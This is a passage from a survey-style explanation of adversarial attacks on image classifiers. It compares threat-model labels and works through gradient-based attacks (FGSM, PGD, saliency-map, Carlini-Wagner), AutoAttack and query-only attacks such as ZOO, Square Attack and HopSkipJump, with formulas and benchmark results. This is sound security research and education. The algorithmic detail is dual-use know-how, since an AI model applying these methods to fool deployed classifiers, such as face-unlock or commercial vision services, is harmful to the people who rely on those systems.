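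*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) gives examples of most of these. A service that compares faces may return only "match" or "no match". Google's Cloud Vision draws on tens of thousands of possible labels. Ordinary customers would have little use for a probability for each one, and services of this kind usually return only the few most probable. A model may also run on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor. The attacker can then query the model without limit but cannot read its weights.

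At the other extreme, an attacker writes malware for a victim's computer and cannot query the malware filter there. Suya and colleagues classify this as no interactive access. Duddu and colleagues use it as their example of "one-shot" access, because they count the attack itself as a query.

Publishing a model's weights does the most to change what an attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, notes that usually only a developer's own teams have complete knowledge of a model, and that open-source models are particularly exposed. But a download is often incomplete. If a company trains a public model further on its own data, an attacker can download the original but not the company's version. That attacker knows the layout and the starting weights, which is less than the architecture level requires but much more than an oracle provides.

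The developer's choice of deployment determines what an attacker knows at first, but the attacker may learn more later. For example, Duddu and colleagues mention side-channel attacks, which use physical or system-level traces of a computation to recover a locked model's layout and some of its weights.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Few papers use the five levels today. Most describe the attacker as white-box, grey-box or black-box. In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues define the three as follows:

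- White-box: the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters, which are the settings that developers choose before training.
- Black-box: the attacker has minimal knowledge or none. They may be able to query the model but know nothing else about how its developers trained it.
- Grey-box: the attacker's knowledge lies anywhere in between. They may know the architecture without the weights, or the model and its weights without the training data. They may also have data with the same distribution as the training data, or know the features. The report notes that the features matter in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where software often extracts them before the model is trained.

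Under these definitions, only the top level of the 2015 grid is white-box. The oracle level is black-box, and presumably the samples level is too. The two levels in between are grey-box, so an attacker who knows all the model's weights is in the same class as one who knows none. The attack Papernot and colleagues propose is also grey-box, because it uses the weights but not the training data. Most researchers would call it white-box, with good reason, because calculating the gradient does not involve the training data.

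Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. The table compares NIST's definitions with those in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* and those of Duddu and colleagues.

| What the attacker has | Vassilev and colleagues | *Beyond Vulnerabilities* | Duddu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and weights, but no training data | Grey-box | White-box | White-box |
| Layout, but no weights | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
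| Data similar to the training data, but neither layout nor weights | Grey-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Queries only | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |

The three sources agree on which label, such as "white-box" or "black-box", applies to an attacker who knows only the model's architecture and to one who can only query the model. They disagree on how knowledge of the data affects the label. Duddu and colleagues describe that knowledge separately, so having similar data does not change the label.

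Other definitions add to the confusion. *TabAttackBench* requires a white-box attacker to know the distribution of the training data, which is more than having only the model but less than having the data. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), a grey-box attacker may know the architecture, the hyperparameters or part of the training data, but not the full set of weights. This excludes an attacker who has the weights but no training data, which NIST gives as an example of grey-box. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risk of such attacks, classes an attacker with a surrogate dataset as grey-box, but also describes black-box attackers as often relying on a substitute model. An attacker who trains a substitute needs a dataset, and so can fit both descriptions.

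These differences affect how readers understand results. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that recognise wireless devices by the traces that small hardware imperfections leave in their signals. Their black-box attacker has no knowledge of the victim's system and cannot query it. In their first black-box test, this attacker made one network misidentify 88.2% of transmissions.

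But this attacker knew a good deal. They had trained a substitute, a slightly smaller version of the victim's network, on separately recorded signals from the same ten devices that the victim's network had learned to recognise. Under NIST's definitions, having such data would be enough to make this a grey-box attack. Ma and colleagues also tested attackers with other devices and other types of network. When they combined these changes with several further obstacles, the attack still succeeded on 81.7% of transmissions against a different victim network. The attack evidently does not require the same devices, but a reader who sees only "black-box, 88.2%" would misjudge what the attacker needed.

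The same experiments help to fill the gap in the 2015 levels. Ma and colleagues test two grey-box attackers, one who knows the model but not the dataset and one who knows the dataset but not the model. The first did almost as well as a white-box attacker using the same method, which they attribute to the similarity between the substitute and the victim. "Knowing the model" therefore appears to mean knowing its layout and training it again on other signals. For these networks, then, an attacker with the layout and good data would have gained little from knowing the exact weights.

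The terms get more complicated with backdoor attacks, in which someone manipulates a model's training so that the model later reacts to a hidden trigger. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) call an attacker white-box if the attacker knows the architecture and the data distribution, even without the trained weights. This is reasonable for their attack, because the weights do not exist yet when the attacker tampers with the data, but Duddu and colleagues would call the same knowledge grey-box.

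*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, defines grey-box as anything that is neither white-box nor black-box. One of its examples is an attacker who can add malicious data to part of the training set but doesn't control the training, which describes the attacker's abilities without specifying what they know.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) surveys attacks that try to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Its definition of a white-box attacker includes access to the full training set, which makes the attack pointless because the attacker could simply look the record up. The survey also points out that some research presented as black-box is really grey-box, because the attacker knows more than a black-box attacker would.

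The term "adaptive" has two meanings. In the NIST report, an adaptive attack is designed to account for the model's defences. Duddu and colleagues follow the older usage in computer security, where an adaptive attacker chooses each query based on the answers to earlier ones.

A paper can avoid most of these problems by stating separately whether the attacker has the model's weights, its architecture, data similar to its training data, and the ability to query it. A label such as "white-box" or "black-box" adds little to this list and cannot replace it.

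### A finer division of black-box attacks

Suya and colleagues divide the black-box class in roughly this way. They collected 164 attacks on image classifiers, published from 2014 to 2023, and sorted them by four properties:

- Interaction: whether the attacker can query the model before submitting the final input.
- Feedback: whether the model returns only a label, the confidence in the k most probable classes (known as top-k), or the confidence in every class.
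- Data quality: whether the distribution of the attacker's data overlaps with that of the training data completely, partly or not at all. The overlap may be in the images or in their labels.
- Data quantity: whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

An attacker can get feedback only by querying the model, so there are four kinds of access: no queries, or queries with one of three kinds of feedback. Combining these with three grades of data quality and two of data quantity gives 24 kinds of attacker. The 2015 oracle level, a single row in the original grid, covers 18 of them.

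An attacker may also have no data of their own but have downloaded a model that someone else trained on very similar data. Suya and colleagues count the amount of this attacker's data as zero but rate its quality by the data used to train the downloaded model, because the attacker benefits from that data without seeing it. Unlike Duddu and colleagues, they don't include knowledge of the target's layout as a separate property.

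Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of the 24 combinations, including some realistic ones. No attack assumed that the attacker has plenty of data with little or no overlap with the training data, even though most attackers could collect such data from the internet. For instance, someone who wants to fool a medical classifier could easily get a large collection of ordinary photographs. Only one attack was designed for top-k feedback, which many commercial services provide.

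To test whether existing methods would work with top-k feedback, researchers adapted the Square Attack, a random search that normally uses the confidence in every class. The attacker could see only the top class and its confidence, and had up to 100,000 queries to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. The adapted attack did better than the one existing attack for this setting, but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label.

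An attacker who sees a confidence score can always ignore it and run SignFlip, so the extra information cannot make them weaker. The result reflects the attacks that researchers have developed so far. Ranking knowledge levels by measured success can therefore mislead, since a low success rate may only mean that few people have worked on that level.

Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that assumed the attacker knew less, which made the new attack look better than it was. In one case, giving the older attack a substitute model overturned the paper's claim to have the stronger method.

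Even papers that use finer categories can define the same term differently. Suya and colleagues and Duddu and colleagues both describe an attacker's data by its "overlap" with the training data, but Suya and colleagues compare distributions, while Duddu and colleagues compare individual records. An attacker at the 2015 paper's training-data level has new examples from the same distribution as the training data. These examples overlap completely with the training data by Suya and colleagues' definition, but not at all by Duddu and colleagues' definition.

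## What can an attacker who has the weights achieve?

An attacker with the weights can calculate how each output of a network changes with each input value. The same basic method then works for all four goals: the attacker computes a gradient, changes the input slightly in the direction it indicates, and repeats. The goals differ in which quantity the attacker raises or lowers, which input the attacker starts from, and when the attacker stops.

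### One method for four goals

Let p(j) again be the probability of class j. The cross-entropy loss on class j is −ln p(j), which is zero when p(j) is 1 and grows as p(j) falls. Training normally reduces this loss for the correct class. An attacker can raise it for the source class s or lower it for the target class t.

| Goal | Starting input | Each step | The attacker stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
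| Confidence reduction | A given input | Lowers p(s) | p(s) is below a chosen threshold |
| Misclassification | A given input | Raises −ln p(s) | Any other class wins |
| Targeted misclassification | Anything, such as noise | Lowers −ln p(t) | Class t wins |
| Source/target misclassification | A given input | Lowers −ln p(t) | Class t wins |

An attacker can use the same pixel changes to reduce confidence or cause misclassification. The gradient of −ln p(s) is the gradient of p(s) multiplied by −1/p(s), so raising −ln p(s) and lowering p(s) require changing the pixels in the same direction. An attacker who wants a wrong label continues until another class has the highest probability.

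The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. For misclassification, the attacker computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss on s)

and for a chosen class

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss on t)

The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, ε. If the network were linear, no other change within that L∞ limit would do better. The stop-sign calculation at the start used one such step, which moved each of 10,000 pixels by 0.025.

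Because real networks are not linear, the rates at the original image soon go out of date. The iterative version takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in the same way and usually starts from a random point within the limit. For an objective f that the attacker wants to raise, each step is

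x(k+1) = P( x(k) + η · gradient of f at x(k) )

where η is the step size and P moves the result to the nearest permitted image. With an L∞ limit, attackers normally use the sign of the gradient here too.

An attacker can set a limit on the size of the perturbation and look for the worst error within it, or choose the error and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calls these "constrained" and "optimized" perturbations. Either approach can be used to cause any misclassification or to force a class the attacker has chosen. Of the twelve attacks the paper tabulates, eleven can do both, and DeepFool can only cause misclassification.

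Dong and colleagues calculate the success rate differently for the two goals. For misclassification, they count successes only among images that the model classified correctly before the attack, while for a chosen class they count successes among all images. Two attacks with a success rate of 90% may therefore have fooled the model on different numbers of images.

### The saliency-map algorithm

Papernot and colleagues designed their algorithm to cause source/target misclassification by altering few pixels. It starts from the Jacobian, which they call the forward derivative. This is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input. For their two-input AND network, the table has two entries. Between (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43), the output rises from 0.11 to 0.95, so the entry for the second input averages 0.84 / 0.06 = 14. (The paper prints the change in the input as 0.05.) For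 a digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries. The attacker computes them layer by layer from the input to the output using the chain rule. This requires the weights, a network without loops, and units whose outputs change smoothly.

The attacker then turns the table into a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how useful it would be to brighten. For pixel i, let a be the rate at which the target class's output rises, and b the sum of the rates for all the other classes. The score is

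S(i) = 0 if a < 0 or b > 0

S(i) = a × |b| otherwise

The two sign conditions reject any pixel that would lower the target class, and any pixel that would raise the other classes taken together.

The attacker has to check both conditions because the scores in the layer before the softmax can all rise together. Papernot and colleagues take their rates from that layer because the softmax produces extreme values that make the map less accurate. If they used probabilities, one condition would be enough, because probabilities add up to 1. Whatever the target class gained the others would lose, and b would always equal −a.

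Very few single pixels pass both tests, so the algorithm scores pairs. In the paper's example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails on its own. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which passes with a score of about 26.6. The full procedure for the digits is:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and pick the best pair.
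3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network outputs the target class, if the number of altered pixels has reached the limit, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

The algorithm never reverses an earlier choice, so it may brighten pixels that turn out to be unnecessary. Searching pairs also takes a lot of computation. A digit image has about 307,000 pairs. Carlini and Wagner later recorded the algorithm as failing on ImageNet images, where every step would require about 2³⁶ operations.

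They also found that the map is flawed because the sum b gives every other class the same weight, including classes the model has no chance of predicting. If changing a pixel would raise the target's score by 10 and the least likely class's score by 15, the algorithm may reject that pixel, even though the least likely class would still have a far lower score.

### The digit experiment

Papernot and colleagues took 30,000 images of handwritten digits, a third of them from the network's training set, and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits. Of the 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded. A successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average and took less than a second. The success rate was 97.05% for both training and test images, so starting with images the network had trained on gave the attacker no advantage.

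The researchers limited the attack to altering 14.5% of the pixels because they had observed that a higher limit brought few further successes. At two pixels per step, this allows 56 steps, or 112 pixels. In a smaller run of 9,000 attempts, they darkened pixels instead of brightening them, and only 64.7% succeeded. They suggest that darkening removes information the network needs to recognise the target digit. An attacker who knows the weights is therefore not guaranteed to succeed if they can change the input in only one direction.

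An online study tested whether people could still read the altered digits. Participants named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They still named about 90% correctly when the distortion was at most 14.29% (112 pixels), but only 71% beyond that. Nearly all the successful attacks therefore produced adversarial examples in the usual sense. The paper also claims that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but the study does not support this, because participants reported which digit they saw and not whether anything looked odd. The perturbation can add dozens of fully bright specks to a dark background, and these are easy to see.

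### Leaving the source class and reaching the target

The difficulty of the attack varied across the 90 pairs of source and target digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into another digit, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. The digits 1 and 7 were very hard to reach as targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks to see at which stage difficult source-target pairs needed more pixel changes. These pairs needed more changes to move the image out of its source class, but after that, all pairs needed a similar amount of further change to reach the target class. They link this to the network's greater confidence in some source classes than in others.

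This matters for the ordering of the goals because an input that leaves its source class is already misclassified, and the remaining distance is the extra needed to reach a chosen class. If that extra distance is about the same for every pair of source and target classes, the difficulty of source/target misclassification depends mostly on how hard it is to leave the source class.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm steers towards the target class from the first step. An image being turned into a 1 may therefore change much more before it leaves its source class than it would if the algorithm aimed only to leave that class. Confidence in the source class also cannot explain why a given image is harder to turn into a 1 than into an 8, since the starting confidence is the same in both cases. A more likely reason is that the algorithm could only add bright pixels, and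 a 1 has few of them.

Papernot and colleagues also defined an "adversarial distance" to predict an attack's difficulty without running it. It equals 1 minus the share of entries in the first saliency map that are above zero, so an image with few useful pixels for a given target is far from that target. Averaged over pairs of digits, the predictions resembled the measured difficulty. The measure ignores how useful each pixel is, so an image with a few very useful pixels would look safer than it is.

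### The easiest and the hardest wrong class

Measuring the surcharge properly requires a strong attack on each wrong class separately. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built one for each of the three common norms. Their L2 attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ )

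The scores are again those before the softmax, and κ is the margin by which the target class must lead. With κ = 0, the value they used, f is positive while another class is ahead and zero once the target leads. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target class relative to keeping the change small. If c is too low, the attack barely changes the image, and if it is too high, the attack reaches the target with a larger change than necessary. They therefore search for the smallest c that still reaches the target.

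"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven versions of f, the function the attack minimizes. One version uses the difference between the target's score and that of its strongest rival, and another uses the same difference in probabilities. When the target was a random wrong digit, the version with scores succeeded in 100% of cases and the version with probabilities in 44%. Near an ordinary image, a confident network's probabilities hardly respond to small changes, so their gradient barely guides the search. An attacker who has the weights can therefore still fail often by choosing a poor objective.

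Carlini and Wagner then measured the distance to the easiest wrong class, a random wrong class and the hardest one. The distance to the easiest class is how far an input must be moved to be misclassified at all. The table gives the average L2 distance their attack needed, and the success rates of the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, which use L∞ distance. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, the table lists an untargeted attack in place of the easiest class, and the class the network considered least likely in place of the hardest.

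| Images | Wrong class | L2 distance, Carlini and Wagner | Success of a single gradient step | Success of repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Easiest | 1.36 | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | Random | 1.76 | 42% | 100% |
| Digits | Hardest | 2.60 | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 0.17 | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.33 | 51% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 0.51 | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Any | 0.32 | 100% | 100% |
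| ImageNet | Random | 0.96 | 2% | 99% |
| ImageNet | Least likely | 2.22 | 0% | 98% |

Their own attack succeeded every time. The change needed to reach the hardest wrong class was larger than the change needed to reach the easiest, by a factor of 1.9 on the digits, 3 on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 ratio is somewhat inflated because that network was only 80% accurate, and an image it already misclassified needed no change to reach its easiest wrong class.

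On ImageNet, an attack that took a single gradient step caused some error every time but reached a random target class only 2% of the time. Repeating the step raised the success rate for targets to 99%, so most of the apparent difficulty of reaching a chosen class came from the weakness of the attack. Even with a strong attack, reaching a chosen class requires a larger change to the image than causing any error does, and how much larger depends on the norm used to measure the change. On ImageNet, reaching the least likely class required altering about 108 times as many pixels as causing any error (5,200 against 48), but the largest change to a single pixel was only about 2.5 times as large (0.01 against 0.004).

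The ratios grow with image size, which seems to contradict the claim by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues that the extra perturbation becomes negligible as the number of input values rises. The two findings are compatible if the extra perturbation is measured relative to image size. Spread evenly over all input values, the difference between the easiest and the hardest class is about 0.044 per value for the digits and 0.004 for ImageNet. This comparison is only suggestive, because the networks and the number of classes also differ.

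The saliency map attack also changed many more pixels than necessary. Carlini and Wagner ran it and their own L0 attack on the same digit network with random targets. The saliency map attack changed an average of 45 or 56 pixels, depending on whether it used probabilities or scores, while their L0 attack changed 16.

For targeted misclassification, they repeated the blank-image experiment, in which four of the ten images produced by the saliency map attack had looked like the intended digit. With the stronger attacks, none of the digits was recognisable. The classifier already labelled the all-black image a 1 and the all-white image an 8, so an attacker who can choose the starting input doesn't need to change it to reach those two classes.

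### Why AutoAttack aims at particular classes

Developers of defences often tested them with attacks that failed for avoidable reasons. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack measures a model's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after each of the four attacks alters them by no more than a fixed limit.

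Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their step size. They start with steps of twice the permitted perturbation and check progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the objective, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and resume from the best image so far. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, the Square Attack, doesn't use the weights.

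AutoAttack tests only for misclassification, but two of its attacks, FAB and one version of PGD, aim at specific wrong classes. Each tries in turn the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so this covers every wrong class.

An untargeted search can miss a misclassification that a targeted search would find, because of how it chooses its direction. Suppose a network scores the source class 5, class B 4 and class C 1, and the attacker tries to close the gap between the source class and its strongest rival. Every step then pushes towards B. If C can overtake the source class within the permitted limit but B cannot, the search may fail even though one aimed at C would succeed. Any wrong class counts as a misclassification, so targeting each one separately is a thorough way to search.

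Croce and Hein compared the two approaches on models with published defences. On photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), the targeted PGD attack found more misclassifications than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases. For one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack, which tried nine target classes while the untargeted attack had five random restarts. Extra attempts cannot fully explain the difference, because the untargeted attack mostly did better on handwritten digits, by small margins.

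Another reason for using the targeted version of FAB was that it needs less computation. The untargeted version has to compute a gradient for every class at every step, which is impractical with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the source class and one target class.

The targeted PGD attack also replaces the cross-entropy loss. If a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of that loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which changes no label. Croce and Hein use

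−(score of s − score of t) / (highest score − average of the third and fourth highest)

Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The targeted attack with the new loss reduced one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 81.30% to 41.16%. PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 79.67%, which would suggest a nearly perfect defence.

Source/target misclassification is a harder goal than plain misclassification, but attacks built for it are better at finding plain misclassifications. It is still the harder goal, because difficulty here depends on which misclassified images exist within a given distance of the original image, not on how easily a particular search finds them.

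AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the figure in the original paper for all but one of 49 models without random components. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and one digit classifier fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Another digit classifier kept 93.96%, and its developers had proved that no attack within the limit could bring it below 93.32%. Even an attacker with the weights and unlimited time could therefore lower its accuracy by less than one percentage point more than AutoAttack did.

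### Robust accuracy in 2026

An attacker who has the weights can still reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, lists one such CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two undefended face-recognition networks fell from 95.8% and 95.0% to zero when every pixel could change by up to 0.031.

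The same experiments show why AutoAttack combines several attacks. On one network, which had a defence meant to protect the privacy of its training data, each PGD attack alone left 0.9% of the test images correctly classified and FAB left 16.9%, but no image was classified correctly under every attack. The Square Attack, which doesn't use the weights, left 88.8%, so success against this network depended almost entirely on having the weights.

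Developers can do much better with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 defended models on RobustBench in July 2026. The table gives the most robust model and the average in each category. A limit of 8/255 is eight steps on the 256-step brightness scale.

| Images and limit | Top model, unaltered images | Top model, under attack | Average of all models, under attack |
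|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

In 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested at the 8/255 limit reached 59.53%, so the record has since risen by about 16 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the 2026 figures may understate what developers can now achieve. The figures also depend on the chosen limits, as Dong and colleagues found that which of two defences performs better can change with the size of the permitted perturbation.

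Making a model robust also reduces its accuracy. Bunzel found that the defended CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 category were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than undefended models with the same or a similar architecture. A company that expects few attacks may reasonably decide not to defend its model, which would then be as exposed as the undefended networks above.

All these figures concern misclassification. For the top CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 limit, the attacks reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 75.28%, so about 18 of every 100 test images went from right to wrong. AutoAttack may have missed some successful attacks, so the true number may be higher. If the count is complete, an attacker who needs an image classified as one particular wrong class can succeed on at most those 18 images, and probably fewer. Robust accuracy does not give a similar limit for targeted misclassification,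 because an attacker with that goal may submit any input, not only one within 8/255 of a photograph.

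## What can an attacker who can only query the model achieve?

An attacker without the weights cannot calculate a gradient, but can change an input, submit it again and compare the outputs. Researchers call an attack score-based if it uses the probabilities the model returns, and label-only or decision-based if it uses only the predicted class.

### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

Two queries to the small linear classifier, at (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.51), were enough to estimate how quickly the probability of B rises with y. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did the same for image classifiers. They estimate the rate for input value i as

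rate(i) ≈ [ f(x + h·e(i)) − f(x − h·e(i)) ] / 2h

where f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, e(i) stands for a change to value i alone, and h is 0.0001. They adapted f from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which uses the scores before the softmax. An attacker who only queries the model cannot see those scores, so they use the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which differ from each other by the same amounts.

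Estimating a gradient from queries alone takes many queries. Inception-v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, takes 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values. At two queries per value, estimating one gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. The ZOO attack therefore updates only 128 values at a time. It also starts with a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, which it enlarges to fit the image, and can later switch to finer grids and concentrate on the regions that have changed most.

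With 1,500 such updates, or about 384,000 queries, ZOO made Inception-v3 misclassify 88.9% of 150 photographs. The average L2 distance was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for an attack that used the model's weights. The paper reports one attack on this network that targeted a chosen class, a deliberately difficult case in which ZOO had to make the network classify a bagel as a grand piano. ZOO first succeeded after 15,227 updates, or about 3.9 million queries.

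Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing all the pixels at once. They add a pattern of random noise u to the image, subtract the same pattern from it, and compare the two probabilities of the target class t. With m patterns, the estimated gradient is

g ≈ (1 / 2σm) × the sum of [ p(t) at x + σu − p(t) at x − σu ] · u

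where σ sets the strength of the noise. A pattern that raises the target's probability counts towards the estimate, and one that lowers it counts against. They used 50 queries per estimate, or 25 patterns. So few patterns cannot reveal 268,203 separate rates, but the estimate points roughly the right way on average, and the attacker can use it in ordinary PGD steps. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, the attack forced Inception-v3 to output a randomly chosen class for 99.2% of 1,000 images. The median was 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps.

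### Searching at random

An attacker can also do without a gradient, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues showed in *Square Attack* (2019). For an L∞ limit of ε, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which moves the colour values up or down by ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε at random.
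3. Query the model. Keep the change if it reduces the source class's lead over its strongest rival, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes.

Each attempt uses one query. Squares work well because convolutional networks process an image through small square filters, and a solid patch fills more of these filters than scattered pixels do. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

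To make the model output a chosen class t, the attack lowers −ln p(t) instead. The researchers first tried to reduce the lead that the highest-scoring other class had over t, but this took more queries. They suspect that with 1,000 classes, a different class keeps taking the lead, so successive changes to the input tend to cancel each other.

### Walking along the boundary

If the model returns only a label, most small changes to an image leave the output unchanged, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. Label-only attacks therefore start from an input that the model already puts in a class the attacker wants. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first effective attack of this type for large image networks, the Boundary Attack. It takes a random step sideways, at a constant distance from the original image, and then a small step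 towards the original. It keeps a step only if the model still assigns a wanted class. The attack adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them stay in a wanted class, a sign that the boundary between classes is almost straight at that scale.

For misclassification, the starting point can be any random noise that the model labels differently from the original. For source/target misclassification, it must be an image the model assigns to the target class. Such an image meets the output condition of targeted misclassification, the third goal in the 2015 grid, so a solution to that goal can serve as the starting point for source/target misclassification, the fourth. Often an ordinary photograph is enough. To get a picture of a tiger cat classified as a Dalmatian, Brendel and colleagues started with a photograph of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see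 only a cat, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian. An attacker who has no image of the target class, such as a photo of a stranger whose face opens a door lock, has to achieve targeted misclassification first.

Suppose the attacker wants to move the point (1, 0.5) into class C in the small classifier and knows that the model puts (−1, 0.5) there. The attacker can find the boundary near (−0.5, 0.5) in about ten queries by repeatedly halving the line between the two points. This boundary point is 1.5 away from the original point. The walk then follows the boundary between B and C diagonally to (0, 0), which reduces the distance to 1.12, the smallest that any attack can achieve.

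On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those from attacks that use the model's weights. It needed about 1.2 million queries per image to finish, although far fewer were enough to produce a change people would not notice. By comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the weights, took 16,000 queries and as many gradient calculations. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from the company Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the name each model returned. Some perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet, but most were larger and a few left slightly noticeable noise.

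The Boundary Attack discards every step that loses the wanted label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the lost labels as information. Their attack first halves the line to the original image until it reaches the boundary. It then submits 100 or more copies of the boundary image, each with a different small noise pattern u, and computes

v = the average of φ·u over all copies

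where φ is +1 if the copy has a wanted label and −1 if it does not. The direction v points away from the boundary into the wanted region. The attack takes a step that way, halves the step until the label is a wanted one, and returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original. Measuring at the boundary matters because roughly half the copies fall on each side there. Far from the boundary, all the copies would get the same label and v would say nothing about its direction.

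With 1,000 queries per image on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump caused misclassification at a median L∞ distance of 0.057 from the original image, compared with 0.262 for the Boundary Attack. Both methods are still standard. *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (2025) cites both as examples of black-box attacks and describes HopSkipJump as suited to limited query budgets.

### What each goal costs in queries

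The table compares attacks on two ImageNet networks at an L∞ limit of 0.05, which is about 13 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. The first six rows give the median number of queries. HopSkipJump searches for the smallest perturbation instead of working within a limit, so its rows give the number of queries after which half of the perturbed images were within 0.05 of the originals.

| Network | Attacker sees | Goal | Attack | Queries | Success |
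|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Every probability | Misclassification | Square Attack | 24 | 99.7% |
| Inception-v3 | Every probability | Source/target | Square Attack | 2,859 | 100% |
| Inception-v3 | Every probability | Source/target | Ilyas and colleagues | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Inception-v3 | Top class and its probability | Source/target | Ilyas and colleagues | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Inception-v3 | Label only | Source/target | Ilyas and colleagues | 2.7 million | 90% |
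| ResNet-50 | Every probability | Misclassification | Square Attack | 11 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Label only | Misclassification | HopSkipJump | 1,000 to 5,000 | Half the images |
| ResNet-50 | Label only | Source/target | HopSkipJump | More than 20,000 | Under half at 20,000 |

On Inception-v3, the Square Attack appears to succeed slightly more often at the harder goal of forcing a chosen class than at causing any wrong class. This is because the researchers allowed 100,000 queries per image for a chosen class and only 10,000 for any wrong class. With equal query budgets, an attacker can cause any wrong class at least as often as a chosen one.

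The median number of queries needed for a chosen class is about 120 times the median for any wrong class, but the mean is only 23 times as high (4,584 against 197). This is because most images take very few queries to get misclassified, and a few difficult ones raise the mean. Four other score-based attacks that the paper lists for both goals needed between 10 and 26 times as many queries on average for a chosen class. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the model's weights, had to move an ImageNet image only three times as far to reach a random target class as to reach the nearest wrong class.

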